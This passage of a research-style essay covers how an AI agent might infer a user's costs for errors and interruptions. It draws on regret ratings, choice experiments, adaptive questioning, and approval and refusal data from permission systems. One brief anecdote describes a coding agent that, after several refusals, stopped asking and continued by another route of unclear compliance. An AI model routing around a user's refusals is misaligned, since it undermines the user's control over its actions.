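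The 2010 paper by Tsalatsanis and colleagues also contains a slip that a developer should not copy. It puts the threshold at 100% for a doctor who would feel no regret over unnecessary treatment, but the paper's own formula approaches zero in that case. Zero makes more sense, since such a doctor has no reason to withhold treatment.

Agents also cause a kind of regret that the two scales don't measure, which Pochampally and colleagues call *delegation regret*. Their participants disliked the agent acting without a preview even when they rated the result a success. Suppose the freelancer would pay 25 cents to avoid having even a correct invoice sent without her approval. Her threshold rises from 0.99 to about 0.995, which halves the chance of error she should accept. If she would pay more to avoid this than to avoid a question, the assistant should never send an invoice without asking, however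 sure it was.

### From regret ratings to a hospice referral

A year later, in *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, the group (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) built the scales into a web tool for deciding when to refer a terminally ill patient to a hospice. The patient, or someone speaking for her, is first interviewed to rate her regret over a missed referral and over an unnecessary one. The tool turns the ratings into a threshold. It then recommends referral, continued treatment, or a decision based on SUPPORT, a statistical model that predicts survival over 180 days. In the last case, it recommends referral if the predicted probability of death is at or above the patient's threshold. She can choose to see the recommendation without her probability of dying.

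The tool also accounts for the harms and benefits of each option and any harm from the prognostic test. A more harmful test narrows the range of thresholds for which testing is the best strategy, just as a greater burden of asking narrows the range in which an agent should ask. Side effects may be counted twice, because a patient who imagines continuing a useless treatment has probably already included them in her rating.

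An earlier controlled trial found that giving hospitals SUPPORT's predictions did not improve care. Tsalatsanis and colleagues suspected this was partly because nothing connected the predictions to a decision. Their prototype tool made that connection, but the trial to test it was still being planned.

A later paper by Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (2015), compares the threshold derived from a doctor's regret ratings with one calculated from published evidence on benefits and harms. The two can differ by an amount that varies between doctors. The model aims to explain why doctors decide differently, so it doesn't settle which threshold is better. If an agent found a wide gap between a user's regret threshold and the one calculated from repair costs, it would have reason to ask the user what else she stands to lose.

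### Permission rules as cost ranges

The permissions that many users have already set give a rough indication of what a mistake would cost them. Michael and Roesner found that some research systems offer "Always", "Once" and "Never", and that the Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". If a user chose sensibly, we can infer bounds on her costs from each setting.

Suppose the freelancer believes that her assistant gets 95% of a certain kind of action right, and that she would catch every mistake if asked. Under the basic rule, choosing "allow" then implies that her cost ratio is below 20, and choosing "ask" implies that it is above 20.

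"Never" makes sense when asking is not safe enough or not worth the trouble. Suppose she would catch only nine in ten mistakes, a question costs her 50 cents, and leaving a correct action undone costs her $10. On average, going ahead then costs 0.05C, asking costs $0.50 + 0.005C, and leaving the action undone costs $9.50. Comparing the three options gives these ranges:

| Rule | Implied error cost (C) | Implied cost ratio (C/k) |
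|---|---|---|
| Allow | Below about $11 | Below about 22 |
| Ask | About $11 to $1,800 | About 22 to 3,600 |
| Never | Above $1,800 | Above 3,600 |

The ranges depend on how often she thinks the agent is right and on what she loses if the action is left undone. If she thought the agent was right 99% of the time, the boundary between "allow" and "ask" would be about $56. If instead leaving the action undone cost her only 30 cents, "never" would be better for her than "ask" whatever a mistake cost, and choosing it would imply only that C was above about $6. A ban can therefore mean that the action is dangerous or merely that she has little use for it.

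A rule with a number in it is more informative. If a user lets the assistant make payments of up to $20 without asking, and she thinks 95% of them will be right, she accepts an average loss of $1 on a $20 payment, assuming a wrong payment loses the full amount. That $1 is the implied cost to her of being asked, if she would catch every wrong payment when asked.

These readings also hold only if she had a real choice. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode, so confirming every action there was not evidence that a user's costs were high. Even with a full set of options, people may choose a setting for convenience or leave the default in place.

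### Effort, precision and assumptions

According to Tsalatsanis and colleagues, no technique for eliciting preferences about treatment has proved better than the others. For agents, the choice of technique depends mostly on how large the costs are and how much of the user's time the questions may take.

| Method | Effort | Precision | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money question | One price per mistake | Covers costs of any size, but the wording can change the answer severalfold | She can put a price on embarrassment and lost trust |
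| Standard gamble | Several choices per mistake | Fine in principle, unreliable for rare mistakes | She weighs small chances in proportion |
| Single rating | A few seconds | Gives an order only | She uses the scale consistently |
| Tolerance question | One number | Very coarse below about 5 in 100 | She pictures the questions as well as the mistakes |
| Paired regret ratings | Two ratings | Cost ratios up to about 100 | A rating of 60 is twice as bad as 30 |
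| Permission rule | One click | A wide range | She knows how often the agent is wrong |

A sensible procedure would start with permission rules and ask for more only where the answer could change what the agent does. If the assistant is usually about 97% sure of its invoices, it only needs to find out whether a mistake is more than 33 times as bad for the freelancer as being asked a question, not whether the mistake costs her $50 or $80. It can ask whether she would rather answer 33 questions or have one invoice go to the wrong client.

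## What can be learned from choices between imagined outcomes?

A user may not be able to say whether a misdirected email is 5 or 50 times as bad as being asked a question, but she may still know which of two imagined months with her assistant she would prefer. Researchers in marketing, health economics and political science use such choices to work out how people value things that are hard to price. For an agent, these choices can show how many questions a user would put up with to avoid one mistake.

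### From choices to a cost ratio

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between packages of outcomes that differ in several ways at once. Suppose the freelance designer has to choose between two assistants. Over a month, Assistant A would ask her 40 questions and send one email to the wrong person. Assistant B would ask 10 questions and send three emails to the wrong person. The usual analysis gives each package a value, V, that falls with every wrong email and every question:

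V = −a × (wrong emails) − b × (questions)

A *logit model* then turns the two values into the probability that she chooses A, where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the given power:

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Software finds the a and b that best fit all the choices. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.03, A is worth −1.8 and B is worth −2.1, and she has a 57% chance of choosing A under the model. The cost ratio C/k is a/b, or 20, so one wrong email is as bad for her as 20 questions. Under the basic rule, her threshold is then 0.95. If a question costs her 50 cents, a wrong email costs her $10.

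Only the ratio between a and b matters to the agent. Their sizes also depend on how consistently people choose. If both were ten times as large, she would choose A 95% of the time under the model, but a wrong email would still be as bad as 20 questions.

The ratio comes from the coefficients of a fitted model, and other summaries of the same kind of experiment can't replace it. For example, in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) report how much each feature of a hiring system raises the chance that people choose that system, but they warn that these effects are not rates at which people would trade one feature for another.

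A dozen answers from one person are rarely enough to fit such a model, so researchers usually pool answers from hundreds of people. The method is therefore better suited to setting default costs for new users than to learning how much an agent's mistakes cost one freelancer.

### False alarms in cancer screening

Medical researchers have used choices between imagined outcomes for years to measure how bad errors are, because every screening test produces both false positives, which send healthy people for further tests, and false negatives, which miss a disease.

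In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (2025), Hall, Spencer and colleagues asked 250 women in England and Wales to make 12 choices, each between two imaginary tests and no test. The tests differed in how many deaths, false positives, missed cancers and needless cancer treatments they would lead to per 10,000 women over ten years. The fitted coefficient was −0.14 for a death and −0.000681 for a false positive. Dividing the first by the second shows that the women would accept, on average, about 205 extra false positives to avoid one death. The researchers had told them that about 3% of false positives lead to unnecessary surgery, so 205 false positives mean about six needless operations.

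For breast cancer, Hall and colleagues cite a choice experiment by Sicsic and colleagues that found a figure of only 47.8 false positives per life saved. They also cite an older survey by Schwartz and colleagues that asked women directly, in which 63% thought 500 or more was reasonable and 37% would accept 10,000. The two studies differed in more than their method, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the form of the question. But a tenfold disagreement would matter to an agent, since a cost ratio of 50 gives a threshold of 0.98 and a ratio of 500 gives 0.998.

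*Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (Pillay, Guitard and colleagues, 2024), a review of 82 studies, found that a majority of women would accept a few hundred false positives to prevent one death from breast cancer. It rated the certainty of this evidence as low and could not give an upper limit on the number of false positives women would accept.

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) used a simpler design that gives each person their own ratio. The researchers asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to compare two versions of CT colonography, a scan that looks for bowel cancer. The enhanced version would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people but cause up to 4,250 more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false alarms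 to find the most that each participant would accept.

The median was 2,250 extra false alarms per cancer found. The patients were told that the risk of a perforated bowel was 1 in 500 colonoscopies, so they were accepting four or five perforations for one more cancer found, which might not be curable. The 2,250 is per cancer found, whereas the 205 and 47.8 are per death avoided. Finding a cancer doesn't always prevent a death, so the gap between the studies is even wider than it looks.

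For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the median was only 6 false alarms per extra polyp found. Most of this difference came from the numbers built into the scenarios. Participants accepted a rise in the false-alarm rate of 45 percentage points for cancer and 15 for polyps, a threefold difference. But the enhanced scan found 125 extra people with polyps for each extra person with cancer, so the final ratios differed by a factor of 375. Participants saw the counts as well as the percentages and may have meant what their answers implied, but people who looked mainly at the percentages would also have produced a huge gap. A developer who describes an assistant's mistakes in percentages could have the same difficulty when comparing rare mistakes with common ones.

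Patients and professionals also disagreed about how many false alarms to accept. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. Like the professionals, a developer who sets default costs knows more about what can go wrong than the people affected and has less to lose.

### People who refuse to trade

Boone and colleagues analysed answers from 122 people. Thirty of them (25%), including 27 patients, refused to trade and chose the scan that found more cancers however many false alarms it raised. Such a refusal is hard to interpret. The person may have a limit on false alarms per extra cancer found that is above the highest ratio offered, or she may think that no number of false alarms could matter. She may also have simplified a hard task by looking at only one of the numbers.

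To test whether refusals were firm, the researchers showed extra slides about the harms of false alarms to anyone who accepted the most extreme offers. About a third of the people who had at first refused to trade on cancer (16 of 47) agreed to do so after seeing the slides.

Even fewer people weighed the harms in a larger experiment by Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*. Each of 1,018 people in the UK answered nine questions offering two screening programmes and the option of no screening. The researchers used a statistical model to group participants with similar patterns of choice. About a quarter of participants weighed harms against benefits, while about two-thirds concentrated on preventing deaths and nearly always wanted screening. The model predicted that this larger group would choose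 screening at least 76% of the time even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths.

Dividing the published coefficients gives between 110 and 200 false positives per death avoided. The range is wide because the paper rounds one coefficient to a single digit. This is close to the 205 for ovarian cancer. But an average over people who weigh false positives and people who barely consider them may describe both groups poorly. Some of the refusals may also have come from confusion. Most participants found the task difficult, and the researchers had dropped their comprehension questions because people found them intimidating.

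How much of this applies to agents is uncertain. Few mistakes by an email assistant are comparable to a death from cancer, and people also want screening for reasons the numbers don't capture, such as reassurance. Users would probably accept trade-offs more readily for misfiled emails, but they might refuse them just as often for the loss of family photographs.

An agent can treat a refusal as a lower limit on the cost ratio. If the freelancer would rather answer 4,250 questions than lose her project folder, her ratio is at least 4,250 and her threshold at least 0.9997. Recording the ratio as infinite would be a mistake, particularly before she has heard what answering 4,250 questions would be like.

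### Choosing each question from the last answer

A fixed list of questions wastes a lot of the user's time. If she would rather have one wrong email than answer 100 questions, she would also rather have it than answer 1,000, so the second comparison is unnecessary. An adaptive procedure picks each question to split the range that her earlier answers have left open.

Suppose that all the agent knows is that her cost ratio for a wrong email lies between 1 and 10,000. It should halve this range on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 10,000. If her true ratio is 20, the procedure runs as follows:

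| Would you rather answer this many questions or have one email go to the wrong person? | Her choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The wrong email | 1 to 100 |
| 10 | The questions | 10 to 100 |
| 32 | The wrong email | 10 to 32 |
| 18 | The questions | 18 to 32 |

After four error-free answers, the top of the range is less than twice the bottom, and her threshold lies between 0.94 and 0.97. If the range were halved on an ordinary scale instead, the first question would be set at about 5,000, and she would need to give ten answers to narrow the range as much.

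However, the procedure cannot correct a wrong answer. If the freelancer misreads the first question and chooses the 100 questions, the range becomes 100 to 10,000, and the final estimate will be at least five times too high even if the other three answers are correct. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that all four are right is only 66%.

The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer, a strategy that *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses. Asking each of the four questions three times takes 12 questions and raises the chance of four correct results to 89%. Asking each five times takes 20 questions and raises it to 97%. These figures assume that errors are independent. A user who has misunderstood a question will give the same wrong answer every time, so the repeats should at least use different wording.

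Better procedures use the whole history of answers, and information theory helps estimate how many questions they need. If a share s of the answers is wrong, finding the right one of n possible positions takes about log₂(n) / (1 − H(s)) questions on average, according to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022). Here H(s) = −s log₂(s) − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s), which measures the uncertainty that the errors add. The four halvings above distinguish 16 positions, for which the formula gives 4 questions with no errors, about 8 if one answer in ten is wrong, 14 if one in five is wrong and 34 if three in ten are wrong. The formula describes long searches best. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) derives extra terms that matter in a search this short, so a real procedure would probably need somewhat more questions.

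People are likely to make most of their errors when the two options are about equally good, and those errors distort the estimate less. If the freelancer got only the last question in the table wrong, the range would be 10 to 18 instead of 18 to 32, and its upper end would still be close to the true ratio of 20.

### Comparing records of right and wrong decisions

Engineers who build classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "cancer" and "no cancer", must decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) proposed learning this from the person who will rely on the classifier, a procedure they call *metric elicitation*. That person sees how often each of two classifiers makes each kind of correct and incorrect decision, and says which classifier she prefers.

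The method works because each pair of error weights has its own best threshold, so finding the threshold she likes best reveals her weights. As the threshold increases, her preference rises to a single peak and then falls. The search takes five evenly spaced classifiers, has her compare each with its neighbour, keeps the half of the range that contains the peak, and repeats. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that doubling the precision of the estimate takes only one more round of comparisons, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also prove that if she errs only between classifiers she values almost equally, the error in the estimated weights stays within a limit. They tested the method on simulated answers.

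The first test with people came four years later. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to choose between imaginary cancer tests, each described by its results as counts out of 100 patients. Their choices implied that a missed cancer was between about 2 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the person. Each participant then made 15 further choices, and the estimated weights predicted between 73% and 100% of them. Ali and colleagues did not compare this with a simpler method, so it is unclear how much the search improved the predictions.

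In interviews afterwards, every participant knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two tests was easier than putting a number on how bad each error was. This gives some support for using choice methods with users who can't answer a direct question, though the sample of ten people, most with postgraduate degrees, was narrow.

The search is also imprecise at high ratios, because it halves the range of weights on a linear scale and stops when the remaining interval is narrower than 0.05. For the two people with a ratio of 31, the final interval covered every ratio from about 20 to 63. Agents will often need to distinguish between much higher ratios, so they would need a logarithmic search here too.

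With an agent, the two classifiers could be the same assistant set to different thresholds. The freelancer might compare a version that checks with her on 30 of her next 100 emails and gets one wrong with a version that checks on five and gets four wrong. The assistant could then deliver every option she saw. Mistakes that happen once in 10,000 actions would almost never show up in a record of 100, so this comparison would work for misdirected emails but not for deleted folders. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends the method to options that also carry explicit costs and rewards, which for an agent could include the time the user spends answering questions.

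### Stopping when the remaining uncertainty is harmless

An agent doesn't need a precise estimate of a cost if every plausible value leads to the same decision. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies this idea to software that recommends products or configurations. The software keeps track of every set of preferences that fits the user's answers so far. For each possible decision, it calculates the *maximum regret*, the most the user could lose compared with the best decision, given that any of those sets could be her true preferences. It picks the decision with the smallest maximum regret and stops asking questions once that figure is low enough.

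Suppose the freelancer's assistant is 97% sure that an email is addressed correctly, and asking her a question costs her 50 cents. After the first two answers in the table, her cost ratio is between 10 and 100, so a wrong email costs her between $5 and $50. Sending the email without asking would therefore cost her between 15 cents and $1.50 on average. The maximum regret is $1.00 for sending and 35 cents for asking, so for now the assistant should ask. The third answer lowers the upper limit of the ratio to 32. Sending then costs her at most 48 cents on average, which is less than the cost of asking, so the assistant should send the email. It doesn't need the fourth question for emails like this one.

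At 95% confidence, the fourth answer helps but doesn't establish whether asking or going ahead is better. With a ratio between 18 and 32, asking has a maximum regret of 5 cents and going ahead has one of 30 cents. The assistant should therefore ask, though this may waste up to 5 cents each time. Another question about her preferences would cost her at least 50 cents, so it could pay for itself only if she sends at least ten such emails.

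Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways to choose the next question. Always halving the largest remaining uncertainty about the person's preferences has the best theoretical guarantee, but asking only about preferences relevant to the current best decision worked much better in practice. For an agent, this means asking about actions it often takes with a confidence near the threshold, even if the costs of actions it almost never takes are more uncertain.

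The method needs no estimate of how likely each cost is, which is useful with a new user. But a remote possibility of a very high cost can dominate the calculation until an answer rules it out. The basic version also treats every answer as true, so one careless answer can exclude the user's real costs. Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, tested the approach with 40 people using a system that helps students find rental housing. A student can check a recommendation by looking at the flat, but a freelancer has no similar way to check whether an assistant has got the cost of a lost folder right.

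### Experiments with AI systems, and language models as interviewers

Few choice experiments concern agents, and *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) observes that many groups studying human-computer interaction have yet to adopt the method. In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) ran a choice experiment on business agents with 107 professionals. They varied the agent's design, including the control it gives people, but not the number or cost of its mistakes.

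The hiring experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt did vary errors, asking 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices between systems that wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made people 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and involving a human in the decision made them 27.2 points more likely. People also liked having the right to a human review of a rejection, and they valued it about as much when the system made few errors as when it made many.

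The basic rule for agents assumes that users don't mind an agent acting unasked if it gets things right. Users with delegation regret do mind, so a choice experiment would find a lower cost of asking for them than the time spent answering would suggest. Job seekers are a different case because the system judges them rather than working for them.

Better evidence exists that a short series of choices can capture something about one person. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested ways to tailor AI output to individuals. Its 960 participants each made 10 or 20 choices between pairs of options, and the improvements it had found with simulated users carried over to them. But the choices concerned food and images, where people can see what they like. Someone choosing between imagined mistakes has to predict how she would feel. *What to Delegate,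 What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday uses of agents, cautions that such answers may change once people experience real errors.

A language model could make mistakes easier to imagine. Participants in the cancer-test study wanted a description of how each error would affect the patient, and a model with access to the freelancer's files could describe a misdirected invoice using her actual clients and prices. It could also ask a follow-up question when she refused to trade. No published study appears to have tested a language model as an interviewer about the costs of mistakes. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) is fairly close. It used interviews to produce written descriptions of participants' preferences, for agents that could answer surveys or trade surplus solar power on their behalf. According to its title, taking part may lead people to trust such an agent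 too much, and the study planned to compare each agent's survey answers with the person's own. An interviewing model would need the same kind of check, because a vivid description of a mistake can raise the cost a user assigns to it as well as reveal that cost.

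## What do approvals, refusals and corrections reveal about costs?

The freelance designer may answer dozens of permission requests from her assistant in a day. Unlike choices between imagined months, her answers concern real clients and files, and they take no time beyond the interruption. But they are an imperfect measure of error costs, because whether she approves also depends on how risky the action looks to her, what she would lose by refusing, and whether she read the request.

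### What one approval shows

When the assistant asks to send an invoice, the freelancer has some idea of the chance, q, that the invoice is wrong. Approving it costs her qC on average. Refusing costs her L, the average value of what she gives up by not having it sent. If she reads the request and chooses sensibly, she approves when:

qC < L

When a person approves an action, her approval puts an upper limit on the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, but not on the cost alone. If she sees a 1% risk of error and would lose $1 by refusing, her approval shows only that the error would cost her less than $100. If she sees a 0.1% risk, it shows only that the error would cost her less than $1,000. A refusal gives a lower limit in the same way.

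Several decisions can narrow the range if their risks differ. Suppose that refusing always costs her $1. If she approves invoices at risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the 2% approval implies that C is below $50, and the other two add no information. If she then refuses one at 5%, C must be above $20. A hundred more approvals at 1% would not narrow the range further.

These limits depend on her own estimate of the risk, which the assistant can't observe. The assistant may think an invoice has a 3% chance of being wrong, while she has had no trouble for months and puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. If the assistant used its own figure, it would conclude that C is below $33, even though her approval is consistent with anything up to $1,000. For the same reason, the assistant can't tell from her clicks alone whether her trust is growing or the cost of an error is falling.

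A very careful user can be just as hard to learn from. If the freelancer opens every invoice and checks the client's name, she will approve the correct ones and refuse the wrong ones whether a mistake would cost her $5 or $5,000. The assistant learns how often it is right, but it learns about C only from requests she is still unsure about after checking.

### Approvals from people who aren't reading

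Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. An experiment in the same post gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

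Anthropic was promoting a mode that replaces most prompts with automatic checks, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment. People protecting their own files might do better.

Together, the two rates give a rough estimate of how much one answer changes the odds that an action is dangerous. If people approve 97% of safe actions and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies those odds by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89. A refusal multiplies them by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an approval lowers the chance of danger to about 1 in 1,120, and a refusal raises it to about 1 in 220.

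One rate comes from customers doing their own work and the other from paid testers, so both multipliers are only illustrative. The multiplier for refusals is especially sensitive to the rates used because its denominator is so small. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code, with which a refusal would multiply the odds by only 1.9.

Inattention weakens the evidence about costs in a similar way. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether a misdirected invoice would cost the freelancer $50 or $500. It shows her requests that each carry a 1% risk of misdirecting an invoice and would cost her $1 to refuse. If she reads a request, she will approve it if the cost is $50 and refuse it if the cost is $500, so a single approval would show that the cost is $50. But if she reads only 14% of requests and approves the rest unread, each approval is 86% likely even if the cost is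 $500. Ten approvals in a row would then reduce the odds that the cost is $500 to about 22% of their starting value, or to about 60% if she reads only 5% of requests.

This calculation assumes she has a fresh chance of reading each request, but some people may never read any. If a fifth of users approve everything by default, the odds on $500 can't fall below a fifth of their starting value, however many requests a user approves. If the two costs were equally likely at first, the probability of $500 would stay at one in six or higher. At one in six, the expected cost would be $125, and the assistant's threshold would be 0.996 instead of the 0.99 that fits a cost of $50.

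*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and warns developers not to treat them as stable preferences. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing the agent produced. The percentages are self-reported, so the true figures may be higher.

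Attention also varies with the action. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Approval of a deletion is therefore better evidence than approval to read a file, and an agent that assumed equal attention to both would give too little weight to the user's more careful answers.

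Most respondents (82.2%) were also more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do little damage. If the freelancer lets her assistant delete files from a test folder, that is weak evidence that she would allow it in the folder holding her clients' projects.

### Refusals and corrections

People rarely refuse out of habit, so a refusal is usually better evidence than an approval that someone has read the request. But it may not mean that a mistake would be costly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked the people who set permissions for their imagined assistant which data each task needed. Participants refused to share data about 11% of the time when they correctly judged that the task needed it, and 62.5% of the time when they correctly judged that it didn't. Some of this gap may arise because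 the unneeded data was more sensitive, but users also lose nothing by refusing data the task doesn't need. With L close to zero, even a small error cost is enough reason to refuse.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This difference doesn't show that mistakes in plans are more costly. Users lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't yet done the work and can propose another. Plans also contain more decisions that users might want to change. The difference does suggest that people push back more when a request gives them more to consider.

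A refusal can also be narrow or broad. *Let the Agent Do It?* distinguishes forbidding an agent to read a password file from forbidding it to attempt anything that needs a password. One interviewee refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

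A short follow-up question would make refusals easier to interpret. When the freelancer refuses to send an invoice, the assistant could ask whether it has the wrong client, whether this is a bad time, or whether it should never send invoices by itself. The first answer is evidence about the assistant's accuracy, and the second is about the value of acting now. Only the last suggests that mistakes are costly, and she might give that answer just because she likes sending her own invoices.

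Corrections avoid part of the problem, because the mistake has already happened and nobody has to guess how likely it was. If the freelancer spends ten minutes putting misfiled emails back, that time is worth $10 at $60 an hour. Leaving the emails misfiled must have seemed worse to her than losing $10, so C is at least $10. If she notices a misfiled email and leaves it there, the harm is probably smaller than the effort of moving it.

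This works only for mistakes that she notices and can repair, and most of those do little harm. She can't restore a file if the assistant deletes the only copy, so the assistant would learn nothing about the most harmful mistake it could make with her files until it had made it.

### Why a longer record may not help

Even thousands of answers may not separate costs from inattention. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a person's wants and the procedure that turns them into choices. For any set of wants, some procedure would produce exactly the behaviour observed. The freelancer who approves everything could be a sensible person who loses little from mistakes, or a hurried person who loses a lot. In principle, she could even want her invoices to go astray and always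 choose the worst option by her own standards.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation that reverses both what the person wants and how they choose is about as simple as the sensible one, and that some meaningless explanations are even simpler. The agent needs an assumption about how people choose that it can't get from the choices alone.

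The usual assumption is that people tend to pick the better option but make random slips, as in the logit model for imagined choices. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes distort inferences based on this assumption. Approving from habit is a repeated mistake, so under a model that allows only for random slips, a hundred habitual approvals would count as strong evidence that errors do the freelancer very little harm.

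A more realistic assumption is that she weighs the effort of reading against the harm it might prevent. If reading a request takes eight seconds, or about 13 cents of her time, and she sees a 1% risk, she should skip it when C is below about $13. At the end of a tiring day, reading might feel like a $1 cost, and she would skip it when C was below $100. An agent that sees only that she didn't read can't tell which limit applies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) works out the general case of costly attention, recovering a set of preferences and attention costs that fit a person's choices rather than a single value for each.

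*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two kinds of user would leave identical records but want different things, any method that relies only on those records will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however long the records are. This is because the method gives the same mix of answers for both, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

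The same paper points out that reliable statements from the user, or deliberate changes to her situation, can distinguish the two. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about biased users. For every biased user, some unbiased user in another environment would act exactly the same way, so an observer has to intervene to tell them apart.

An assistant could occasionally ask, after an approval, whether the freelancer had checked the client's name. If she had agreed beforehand, it could also plant harmless fake mistakes among the real requests, as Anthropic's vendor did. If she caught three out of ten, the assistant would have a rough measure of her attention, which it also needs for the rule that covers imperfect review. The tests would take up her time, so the assistant couldn't run many, and ten would still leave a wide range of possible catch rates.

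### Systems that learn from past decisions

Existing systems mostly avoid this problem by predicting the user's next answer instead of her costs. Wu and colleagues built one for data sharing. It uses a language model to predict whether a person would allow a new request, given her background, her past decisions, and recommendations based on people whose decisions resemble hers.

The predictions were 66.9% accurate with no past decisions from the person, 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier scenarios, and 85.1% with the full history of 4 to 16 scenarios. Each scenario could involve several pieces of data, so even the smallest history might contain more than four decisions.

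The starting accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69% of the time. Participants allowed it in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. Such a program would also have allowed all the sharing that people wanted to refuse, whereas the model wrongly allowed about 31% of it without history and about 15% with the full history. Accuracy also counts leaking a bank password and withholding a film preference as equal mistakes, while an estimate of costs is meant to distinguish between them.

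The test also excluded more than half of the original answers, because it kept only "always share" and "never share" and dropped those that asked the assistant to check again next time. People probably ask for another check when their decision depends on details. These are the hardest cases, and the ones where an agent most needs to know the costs of a mistake.

A model that learns to predict people's approvals can also learn their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that copied these decisions perfectly would share the same unneeded data on their behalf.

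*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that learns from the decisions a developer makes during the work. Whenever the developer approves or refuses an action, Hedwig updates a formula that scores future actions on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused similar ones. In a demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary, and those below 0.20 required an answer from the developer. Hedwig also saves corrections as short notes and gives the relevant ones to the language model in later sessions. Firm limits, such as never touching a certain folder, are separate, and no number of approvals can loosen them.

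Hedwig could mistake inattention for permissiveness, because it checks in less often with developers who approve at least 90% of requests. Claude Code's average approval rate is 97%, so its typical user would count as permissive by this standard, whether they approve because they trust the agent, because mistakes would cost them little, or because they are tired of being asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against this inference. If a developer has stopped reading requests, asking less often may be reasonable, but the agent should then avoid costly actions rather than take them without asking.

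Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with invented developers. After learning from a cautious developer's decisions, Hedwig asked about six of 11 changes, including all four that a language model acting as judge marked as needing a question. After learning from a permissive developer's decisions, it asked about four changes, none of which the judge marked as needing one. Each test ran once, and no real users took part.

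The published coefficients also seem backwards. By the paper's explanation of their signs, the cautious developer's decisions made Hedwig more likely to approve risky kinds of change, and the permissive developer's decisions made it less likely to. The explanation may have the signs reversed. Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible, so approvals of easily undone edits could make it more likely to approve similar edits that can't be undone.

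*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) presents PATH, a model that predicts which permissions a user would grant when some permissions depend on others. To place an order, for example, an agent must be allowed to fill a shopping cart and to use the card details. PATH multiplies the probabilities along these links. Suppose a user would allow the cart with probability 0.9 and the card with probability 0.5, and would allow the order with probability 0.6 given both. PATH calculates the probability that they would allow the order as 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.27. It can never predict that a user would allow the order but refuse the card. But the multiplication treats the cart and card decisions as independent. If everyone who allows the card also allows the cart, the correct figure is 0.30.

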